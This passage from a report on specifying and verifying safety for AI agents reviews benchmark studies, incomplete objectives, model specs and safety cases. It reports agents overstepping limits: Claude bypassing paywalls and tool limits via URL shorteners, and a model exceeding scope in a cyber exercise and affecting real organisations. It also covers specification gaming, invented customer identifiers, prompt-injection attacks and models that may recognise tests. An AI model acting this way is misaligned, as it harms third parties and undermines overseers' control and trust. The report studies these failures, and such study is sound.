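The theorem predicts full conformance, so this result mainly confirms that the software works. It is not evidence that the encoded rules capture everything in the written policies. The last column is more informative because enforcement could have made the agents less useful. Instead, every model in the table completed more tasks within the rules, and the small Qwen model improved most.

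On the 17 retail tasks with a dishonest customer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. If those tasks were a random sample of such attempts, the true failure rate with Agent-C could still be as high as about 16%, at 95% confidence.

### The verifier tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion on the same τ-bench domains. They tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs. In the strictest design, one copy of the model plans, another proposes a tool call, and a third verifies the call against safety rules in its prompt. If the verifier rejects a call, the agent can revise it. After three rejections in a row, the software runs the last proposal anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs.

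Their best-known result is that the verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly in most settings. The 94% comes from one model in one domain, GPT-OSS-20B in retail. The success rates with and without a verifier are more revealing:

| Model and domain | Safe and correct, no verifier | Safe and correct, verifier with rules | Correct but unsafe, verifier with rules |
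|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, so blocking did not cause the low scores. The "tax" the experiment demonstrates is extra computation, since the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as an agent alone.

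Most of the violations were invented identifiers. In one retail run, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test software accepted this, and the agent completed the task without identifying the customer. For GPT-OSS-20B, 93.7% of retail runs contained an invented identifier, but in the strictest design, fewer than half of its retail runs included a rejection or a tool error. So the 94% block rate apparently leaves out most of the invented identifiers.

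Several differences explain why ContrAgent did so much better:

- **The scores measure different things.** ContrAgent's 90% and 98% come from separate sets of tasks, permitted and forbidden. Sah and colleagues require the agent to complete a task and obey every rule in the same run. ContrAgent's scores therefore don't mean that 90% of runs were both safe and correct.
- **The checkers are different.** ContrAgent runs fixed code on constraints that the benchmark supplies. The verifier of Sah and colleagues is a small language model that often can't tell whether an identifier came from the customer or from the agent.
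- **The agents differ in ability.** Without any policy, gemini-2.5-flash completed 91% of the permitted SOPBench tasks. The two small models completed between 5% and 29% of their τ-bench tasks.

The Agent-C study is a closer comparison because it also used τ-bench and counted only tasks that the agent completed within the rules. With Agent-C, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 42% of retail tasks this way, compared with at most 4.4% for either model in the verifier study. The comparison isn't exact, since the two studies used different simulated customers and definitions of a violation. Still, it is good evidence that enforcement doesn't inevitably lead to low safe success, even for small models. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing the prompted verifier with code that rejects any identifier the agent has not obtained from an earlier tool result.

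Agents often fail to finish a task after a rule blocks one of their actions. Sah and colleagues found that the agent completed the task in only 6% to 26% of runs with an intervention, depending on the setting. Miculicich and colleagues compared several responses to a violation. When they blocked the offending tool call without an explanation, the agent completed 45% of its tasks. Explaining the rule and asking for a new plan, without blocking the call, raised this to 62%, but 12% of attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the agent from repeating the action. When they combined blocking with the explanation and request for a new plan, the agent completed 63% of its tasks and no attacks succeeded. A gate for the refund agent should therefore block the call and tell the agent which step is missing.

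### What the rules miss

Checking an agent's tool calls does not catch harm in its text replies. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on recorded runs in which an attacker had hidden instructions in material that the agent read. The contracts, which used no knowledge of the attacks, reduced the average attack success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. In some of these, the harm was in the agent's reply.

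The remaining 18% of missed attacks used calls whose arguments were all legitimate values. An agent can also make such a call by mistake. If a customer has approved orders for a kettle and a toaster and asks for a refund on the kettle, an agent that refunds the toaster breaks no rule about approval, ownership or amount. Detecting the error requires comparing the call with what the customer meant.

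Other rules depend on facts outside the trace. Checking that a refund goes to the original payment method requires the order's payment record, which the agent may never have looked up. Agent-C obtains such facts through functions that the tools' developers write, so a wrong function produces a wrong verdict. Agent-C also assumes that nothing else changes the records between the check and the refund. If two agents handle the same order at once, they could both pass the check before either refund appears in the records. ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report every event accurately.

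Even with complete records, no set of rules about calls captures every norm that a good employee would follow.

### Correct outcomes, broken procedures

Many benchmarks grade an agent only by the final state of a database. An agent can pass such a test by refunding the right amount to the right card without checking the customer's identity. Xiao and colleagues measured how often agents pass despite such violations on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with retail, airline and telecom tasks. They wrote contracts for 37 policy rules that software can check from the agent's tool calls alone, and applied them to 4,464 recorded runs.

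Claude 3.7 reached the correct final state in all four attempts on 60% of retail tasks, 36% of airline tasks and 25% of telecom tasks. It did not complete any task four times without breaking a rule, mostly because one rule forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four correct and compliant attempts rises to 59% in retail, 26% in airline and 19% in telecom.

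Other violations are more serious. In 46% of o4-mini's telecom runs that the benchmark marked as successful, the model acted before looking up the customer's data usage. Skipping that check did no harm in those runs, but it could on a task where the usage is different. A count of violations is therefore useful only if it separates skipped checks from breaches of style.

### How strong the evidence is

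In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. They used GRADE, a scale from medicine, to rate the certainty of the evidence for the field's nine main claims. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", which means further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

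The verifier tax is one of the findings that no other team has replicated. Dantas and colleagues attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block, but agents almost never succeeded safely without a verifier, which suggests that they were taking unsafe routes from the start. The review also cites ProbGuard's 65% reduction in unsafe behaviour, which comes from a single study of household tasks.

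Dantas and colleagues judged 6 of the 38 studies to have a low risk of bias, 14 a moderate risk and 12 a high risk. They could not rate the other 6, which made no empirical claim to assess. The review also has weaknesses, since one person screened the studies and the team did not keep records of each full-text exclusion. Three of the authors later screened a repeated search independently and agreed well.

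The experiments with these five systems and the verifier study all used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models should complete more tasks and recover better after a call is blocked. A fixed rule will block the same calls whichever model proposes them, but a more capable agent may be better at finding a tool or a sequence of permitted calls that the rules don't cover.

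## Specifying safety for open-ended tasks

The refund agent does one job, and a short list of rules covers much of what can go wrong with it. People also give agents much broader jobs. A software developer might type "clean up this code repository" and leave the agent to work unattended. A repository is the folder that holds a program's files and their change history. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the similar example of "clean up my desktop", which an assistant could misunderstand as a request to delete all the files.

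The developer needs a specification of the clean-up that forbids every unacceptable result and still lets the agent do the job. "Change nothing" forbids almost every unacceptable result, but it also forbids cleaning.

### Four difficulties in one request

A natural first draft requires that, in the cleaned repository $s'$, every automated test passes and no code is unused:

$$\text{failing}(s') = 0 \;\wedge\; \text{unused}(s') = 0.$$

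An agent told to ensure that a program has no failing tests can satisfy this requirement by deleting the whole program, including the tests. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a case in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system scored well by spinning in circles around the targets and never finished the race.

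The developer can close the loophole by requiring the program to pass all the original tests, but the draft still doesn't cover side effects. The agent might delete a script that no other code calls but that an accountant runs by hand every January, a settings file that exists nowhere else, or a colleague's unfinished work that looks abandoned. The developer can add a line for each of these, but the list has no clear end because the agent can affect anything it can reach.

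A general rule such as "do no harm to anyone's work" doesn't remove the need for a detailed specification, because "harm" has no agreed formal meaning. Deleting a colleague's failed experiment from three years ago might be harmful, or it might be exactly what the developer wanted. A longer list of effects doesn't help, since someone who knew every effect of the deletion would still have to decide whether it was harmful.

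Clear rules can also conflict. "Remove exposed passwords" and "preserve the history" are both sensible, but the agent can't follow both if an old version of a file contains a database password. To remove the password, the agent has to rewrite the history from that point on, which disrupts every colleague's copy of the repository. If it leaves the history alone, anyone with access can read the password. Which rule should take priority may depend on whether the password still works.

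Finally, rules written in advance cannot name circumstances that nobody foresaw. A court may have ordered the company to preserve its records without the developer knowing, or a colleague may start an urgent repair to the same files while the agent is deleting them. Priorities can settle only known conflicts.

Zheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about cars and drones that contain large general-purpose models. They argue that nobody can completely specify such a system's behaviour at the level of the model, and would instead set precise requirements for the interfaces between components.

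### The comparison with contracts

Lawyers and economists have studied this problem for decades, because contracts have the same gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200". It looks complete, but neither party means to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. A complete contract would state what each party owes in every possible situation. Their reasons why people don't write such contracts mostly carry over to AI systems:

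| Reason | In a contract | In the clean-up request |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of everything | The parties overlook the hurricane | The developer forgets the January script |
| Thinking and drafting take effort | The parties leave out unlikely events | Describing the purpose of every file could take longer than cleaning up by hand |
| Some things are hard to describe or check | A court can't tell how carefully someone worked | No test measures whether code is easy to understand |
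| Better information will come later | The parties plan to renegotiate, or let a court fill the gap | The developer plans to review the result |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a wrong reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour, is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They recommend designing systems on the assumption that the objective has gaps.

A lesson from economics is that when a task is only partly measurable, rewarding the measurable part can draw effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, teachers may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a developer who scores code clean-up agents by the number of lines they delete may get worse code than one who doesn't count lines at all.

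Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill the gaps with implied terms. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase anyway. A worker who broke it could lose money, a job or a good reputation, and would probably feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

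Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that AI systems will need to draw on the norms and institutions around a task, as the worker does. They don't propose building in a fixed set of norms, because norms vary too much. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients, in which case they may care a great deal.

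This was a distant goal in 2018. Language models trained on vast amounts of human writing can now often predict what people would object to. But the worker in the example also has reasons to act on that knowledge, and a model that can describe a norm may not follow it.

### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine when an incomplete objective causes harm. In their model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, and an AI system receives an objective that depends on only $J < L$ of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited. They write this limit as $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute of the state $s$. Each attribute $k$ has a minimum value, $b_k$.

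One example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value $U$ is the sum of these four numbers. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers find well-being and diversity hard to measure, so they tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement.

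Suppose that the service starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system shifts attention evenly:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete objective is useful at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce. After the midpoint, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain in revenue and engagement. The measured score rises throughout, so the designers cannot use it to detect the net loss.

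Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the zeros in the last row are no accident. If the system settles at a final state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad\text{for every omitted attribute } k.$$

The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum in the final state, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

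This result doesn't prove that the person ends up worse off. If the true value had started at 12, an end value of 14.1 would be an improvement. A second theorem gives the conditions under which damage is certain. For every level of value $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if the system changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than $u$. In that case, however low $u$ is, optimising an incomplete objective eventually brings the true value down to $u$ or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

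Diminishing returns are a common way to meet the condition, because the trade between attributes gets steadily worse. The condition fails if two attributes always trade one for one and the person values them equally. One could then rise without limit while the other fell, and their total value would stay the same.

The theorem assumes a system that pursues a fixed objective as far as possible, with attributes that compete for the same resources. A clean-up agent usually stops when it judges the work finished, and it can tidy code without deleting anyone's data. So the theorem doesn't predict that the agent will delete the January script, but it does explain why a more powerful optimiser can do more damage with the same faulty objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly lists the theorem among works on limiting optimisation power. In the example, stopping midway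 would give the best possible result, but the designers would have to know when to stop.

### Agents that work around limits

Recent incidents suggest that unstated limits matter in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by its model Claude:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
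- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using URL-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

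A person who finds data behind a fee normally understands that the owner wants to be paid, even if the employer's instructions don't mention fees. This is an implied term, like the one that stops the worker from breaking the vase. The URL shorteners show a different problem, because the tool had explicit limits and Claude found a route they didn't cover.

In a test with more serious effects, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

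In a September assessment of other cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that its models had never stopped trying to solve the exercises, though in some cases they tried to stop the task. The models had not tried to hide evidence. Researchers then edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so clearer information about the circumstances was not enough to prevent them.

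These incidents resemble the system the theorem describes, which pursues its stated goal at the expense of everything else, but they don't test the theorem. The figure of 9 in 43 isn't an estimate for everyday work either, because the model's task in the exercise was to attack a network. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. The October cases are more relevant to ordinary tasks, but they are selected examples and don't provide a failure rate.

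### Specifications in prose

AI companies write long specifications in ordinary language for open-ended tasks. The best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents are less precise than the specifications in earlier sections, because no program can reliably decide whether a reply complies. Developers in several countries now publish them, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert et al., 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write them and identifies eight open problems.

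OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company combines several kinds of guidance. Hard rules are mostly prohibitions, and neither developers nor users can override them. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else. For grey areas, the company provides lists of considerations to weigh and short examples of good and bad replies.

OpenAI's "chain of command" ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. When an agent cleans up a repository, for example, a developer's instruction to keep the full history would override a user's request to erase it. Text that the model only reads, such as a file in the repository, has no authority, so the agent should ignore the words "delete all backups" if they appear there.

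The considerations for side effects include avoiding irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the goal and preferring steps that someone can undo. An agent that followed them would probably move the January script to an archive folder instead of deleting it. The accountant would still find it missing in January but could restore it. The main advantage of prose guidance over a list of formal rules is that it can cover this case without mentioning scripts or accountants.

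In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It made the change because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part on context, which explains how models should use earlier conversations and other evidence to understand what people want.

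*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. OpenAI moved its guidance on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. It also added a rule at the highest level that the model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or test. A rule like this would have applied to the British exercise, although the model there came from another company.

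Mowshowitz also contrasts the Model Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Good character might guide a model in cases that no rule mentions, as the fourth difficulty requires. But an outsider can more easily show that a model broke a rule than that it lacked a virtue.

#### Testing a prose specification

OpenAI tests its models with Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible, with a few examples for each. The company reports broad improvement from older to newer models, but attributes a small part of it to grading older models against policies written after them.

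This design can detect when a model breaks a rule, but it is much less likely to reveal a missing rule, because each scenario starts from something already in the document. Finding contradictions and gaps requires cases where the text gives two conflicting answers or none. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the new examples in the October version. In many of them, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do when considerations conflict.

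The leaked password is a harder case. Guidance about irreversible actions favours leaving the history alone, while concern for private information favours erasing the password. Under the 2025 version, the model should default to inaction when rules at the highest level conflict, but inaction isn't always safe. If the password works and strangers can read the repository, the risk grows the longer the model does nothing. The best response is probably to leave the history alone and tell the developer immediately to change the password, which requires some understanding of what passwords are for.

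Even a good set of hard cases would give uncertain results. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that the results of testing an AI system's values can vary greatly with simple features of the test's design. A tester would have to try several wordings of each conflict before blaming the specification for a model's inconsistency.

### What each response gives up

Prose can be combined with other responses to incomplete specifications, each of which has a drawback. The simplest is to write a few narrow prohibitions. In the recommendation example, a rule that neither diversity nor well-being may fall below 4 raises the final value from 14.1 to 19.7. If the rule protects only diversity, the final value is 17.0 and well-being still falls to zero. Software can check and enforce narrow prohibitions, as it does with tool calls, but they protect only what somebody thought to include.

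Learned objectives avoid the need to define "harm". People compare pairs of results, and a model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then has no explicit property to give to a verifier, and the preference data can miss the same harms that a written definition would. For example, reviewers who compare two cleaned repositories in June may not notice that one lacks a script the accountant will need in January.

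A penalty for side effects covers things that nobody listed. The system maximises

$$R(s) - \lambda\, d(s, s_0),$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, $s_0$ is the state of the world if the system had done nothing, $d$ measures the difference between the two states and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The choice of $d$ is difficult. If it counts changed files, deleting 200 temporary files costs more than overwriting the only copy of the customers' orders. A penalty can also stop the system from doing something drastic when that is right, such as breaking the vase to deliver urgent medical equipment.

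Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study the strictest version, which keeps every omitted attribute constant. They prove that any gain in a suitably chosen score then also raises the true value. But this version permits no gain in the recommendation example, where all the available attention is in use. Revenue and engagement can't both rise unless diversity or well-being falls, so the true value stays at 16.

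The designers can recover the value lost under the strict penalty by checking the service regularly and changing its objective midway, when the true value is 20. They can also combine these checks with the penalty. The system first trades revenue against diversity while the other two attributes stay constant, which brings revenue and diversity to 5 each and the total to 18. It then does the same with engagement and well-being, and the total reaches 20, the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this combination reaches an optimum in general, under further assumptions about the shapes of $U$ and $C$.

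The proof assumes that people can tell which attributes matter most at each moment, and that the system can't interfere when they change its objective. In the version without the strict penalty, the system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not waste resources. If a system might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

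Reviewing every action also takes a lot of time. If the clean-up agent proposes 400 deletions and the developer spends a minute on each, the review takes almost seven hours. An agent that asks only when it is unsure saves most of that time, but it won't ask about the January script if it is confident that nobody uses the script. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that frequent questions are weak evidence of good intentions, because a badly aligned system could ask about harmless actions and carry out harmful ones without asking.

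The new Model Spec addresses the opposite risk, that a model will decide for the user. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to point out actions the user might regret, such as sending an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

The last response is to revise the specification whenever an incident exposes a gap. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law, since no text can cover every case in advance. It revises the document in response to public feedback, problems found during development, policy changes and new model capabilities. Passages that readers can reasonably interpret in different ways are a common reason for revision.

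Revision is the only one of these responses that directly uses circumstances nobody foresaw, but somebody has to experience them first. That is acceptable if the harm is a deleted file that the developer can restore from a backup, but revision is useless if the first incident is a disaster. Each revision can also create new conflicts, and a test or proof for the old text doesn't automatically apply to the new text. Revisions also take time to reach users. OpenAI says that training can lag behind the document and that a model may apply its training differently in unfamiliar situations.

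### Whether partial specifications can prevent the worst harms

A partial specification might still prevent the worst harms, because they are fewer than the minor ones and people disagree less about them. Even without defining good housekeeping, a developer knows that an agent must not destroy a company's only copy of its program.

The developer can also limit what the agent is able to do. Suppose that it works on a copy of the repository, on a computer with no network connection. Let $\text{Reach}(A)$ be all the states that the agent can bring about with the available actions $A$. If

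$$\text{Reach}(A) \cap \text{Catastrophe} = \emptyset,$$

the original survives whatever the agent intends and however badly it understands the request. The argument needs a definition of catastrophe and an accurate account of what the actions do, but not a complete account of what the developer values. Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI make the same move when they choose narrow properties to prove.

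However, a useful agent usually has to affect something outside its sandbox. The developer will eventually replace the original with the cleaned copy, and any mistake in the copy will then have real consequences. Other tasks, such as negotiating with a supplier, can't be done on a sealed copy at all. The British exercise was supposed to take place on a simulated network, but internet access gave the model a way to reach real organisations.

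Blocking each dangerous action may still allow a dangerous combination of permitted ones. An agent with permission to read customer records and publish documentation could put the records in the documentation without making a forbidden call. OpenAI's October revision forbids the model from getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. The written rule covers this case, but a checker would have to recognise every indirect route to enforce it.

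Narrow prohibitions can also be hard to write. The DNA synthesiser's list of known pathogens, for example, leaves out new ones. Translating a rule into formal language adds further errors. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning.

The case for partial specifications is strong when an agent can cause a harm only through a few channels that engineers can block, or when someone can reverse the harm. For example, if an agent destroys a repository, a backup it can't reach prevents most of the damage. The case is much weaker when the agent can cause the harm through the same messages, web requests or code that it needs for its work. Engineers can still write a rule that forbids the outcome, but whether the agent obeys it depends largely on the model's behavior. They can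 measure that behavior but can't yet prove that the agent will comply.

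## Judging the assembled evidence

Someone at the shop has to decide whether the refund agent may handle real money. Suppose this reviewer has a Lean proof about the gate in front of the payment tool, 3,000 independent test conversations without a failure, and the monitor's logs from a one-month trial. Each supports a different claim, and none is enough by itself to justify deployment.

### Seven questions for the reviewer

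1. What exactly does the developer claim? Nobody can check "the agent is safe". "The gate permits no single refund above the authorised amount" is precise enough to check, including for gaps such as repeated refunds. A claimed failure rate has to come with a confidence level and a description of the conversations in the test.

2. Under which assumptions does the claim hold? The proof assumes that the authorised amount is right, and the test assumes that next month's customers will resemble the sample. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such assumptions into each component's contract, including the quality of its inputs, its response time and how far conditions may drift. The reviewer can then ask how anyone would notice if one of them were false.

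3. Who reviewed the specification? It should be someone who knows the refund policy and did not write the formula. If one language model wrote the gate, its specification and the tests, it may have misread the policy in the same way each time, and all three will agree. Zheng and colleagues would let models draft contracts but not validate them, and want every clause to be traceable to a requirement of the whole system.

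4. Is the system that someone verified the one that will run? For the gate, the reviewer can compare the fingerprint of the tested program with that of the installed one. For the agent, the model version, the prompt, the tools and the settings all have to match. A provider that updates a model without changing its name can make the test results obsolete overnight.

5. Which tools does the reviewer have to trust? The proof depends on Lean and on the software that runs the gate, and verifiers for neural networks have had faults of their own. The test depends on the judge that graded the replies. If the judge misses a random half of all failures, the 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean conversations doubles to 0.2%.

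6. What does the evidence leave uncovered? The reviewer should start from the list of hazards, not from the list of results, and look for hazards with no evidence beside them. A refund on the wrong item, for instance, passes the gate.

7. What happens when an assumption fails? If the policy service goes down, the gate should deny every refund and the agent should hand the customer to a person. The developer can test this by switching the service off. Other failures take time to detect, so the reviewer needs to know how much harm they can do first. If the payment account has a limit of 5,000 dollars a day and staff compare its records with the gate's log every night, a payment route around the gate can cost at most 5,000 dollars before the comparison reveals it.

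### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have written safety cases for decades. The author starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each one. The author must also explain why the smaller claims together are enough to establish the main one.

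For the refund agent, the main claim could be that, with its current model, it may issue refunds of up to 42 dollars without human approval for the next three months. The evidence in this table is invented, but the methods described so far can produce evidence of this kind.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order receives more than the authorised amount in total | Lean proof about the gate, which keeps a running total for each order | The installed gate matches the Lean model | The policy service may authorise the wrong amount |
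| Every payment passes through the gate | Only the gate has the payment password; a month of nightly comparisons found no unexplained payment | The payment provider's records are complete | Someone may add a tool that issues store credit |
| No refund precedes an eligibility check on the same order | A monitor blocks such calls, and blocked all 200 that engineers injected | The shop's software reports every event | The customer may have meant a different order |
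| At most one conversation in 1,000 contains a false statement about a refund | 3,000 independent test conversations without a failure, at 95% confidence | The judge recognises false statements, and customers' requests stay similar | Hostile customers, and a model that behaves differently in tests |
| Staff can correct mistakes within a day | In a drill, staff found and reversed 20 planted errors | Customers or staff notice the error | Some customers never complain |

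The rows depend on one another. If someone adds a second payment route, the proof in the first row is still valid but no longer guarantees a limit on what the shop pays out. The fourth row has the weakest support because it relies on a sample and a judge, while the first three rely mostly on ordinary code.

A more serious problem is that the table has no row for customers who were entitled to a refund and didn't get one. An agent that refused every refund would satisfy the first three claims, and could satisfy the fourth by refusing politely and truthfully. A reviewer who checked the rows one by one could approve all five without noticing the omission, so the author has to justify the list of claims as well as the claims themselves. Here the reviewer should ask for a measured rate of wrongful refusals before approving anything.

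Even if the list of claims is complete, small doubts about each one add up. If each of the five claims has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. The 2% would itself be a judgement, since nobody has a settled method for rating a proof, a sample and a drill on one scale. Zheng and colleagues list combining evidence among the field's open research problems.

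Writing the case as a table makes it easier to maintain. If the shop switches to a new model, the proof about the gate still holds, but the 3,000 conversations have to be run again. If an engineer edits the gate, the proof has to be redone, but the conversations don't have to be rerun. Zheng and colleagues therefore want contracts to have version numbers and to be updated when the model, its training data or the conditions of use change.

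### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 is the closest thing to a general standard for this work. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives guidance on formal methods, simulation and evaluation as complements to ordinary testing. It doesn't prescribe one approach for all AI systems, so it allows formal proof without requiring it. Voting ended in September 2025, but the draft went back to the committee in October and was still unpublished in April 2026.

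The draft also gives a good reason why approval can't be permanent. Developers have tested self-driving cars mostly among human drivers, but traffic changes as more cars drive themselves, and testers may no longer know in advance what the right behaviour is.

Other standards go further and recommend formal methods for certain safety-critical systems. ISO/IEC lists IEC 61508 for industrial electronics, EN 50128 for railway software, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and ISO/IEC 24029-2 for neural networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess a network's robustness. A manufacturer that follows it still has to explain how robustness contributes to the product's safety, because a robust network can still produce wrong outputs.

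Aviation's rules for learned components are unfinished. Certification of ordinary aircraft software relies on tracing every requirement to the code that implements it, and since 2011 manufacturers have been able to replace some tests with formal analysis. But a trained network has no lines of code that correspond to "turn left when the intruder is on the right". SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, formed a joint committee in 2019 to deal with this. Its main document, ED-324/ARP6983, went out for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025).

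That month the committee still expected to publish the standard in June 2026, according to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The target is now 31 December 2026, so the makers of a neural aircraft adviser still have no finished industry standard to certify it against. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the supporting information, the use cases and a separate report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027. The European regulator, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a model is robust, and released a first set of proposed rules for comment in November 2025.

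ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the existing safety standards for road vehicles to AI components. It calls for an assurance argument, which is close to a safety case. The evidence for that argument can include a formal proof.

Outright requirements for formal verification exist only outside AI. The highest assurance level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, requires a formally verified design. Products at that level are small and rarely change, whereas a developer may replace a language model within months.

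### An argument that rests on evaluations

For a frontier language model, nobody can state the main claim as a theorem. Developers test the model in many situations instead, and argue that a serious problem would have shown up or would do limited damage. One of the most detailed arguments of this kind is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in August. Its section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend, makes eight claims, among them:

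- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers.
- The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is already known or that appears only in particular contexts.
- The list of threats is sufficient.

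This has the structure of a safety case, including a claim about how complete the list is. Anthropic also names weaknesses, such as the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The claim about unnoticed misalignment shows how much such an argument depends on judgement. Anthropic supports it with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of the actual training process, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence would miss different problems. If a model could behave well whenever it recognised a test, the experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment might both miss the misalignment, and having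 both would add little to having one.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

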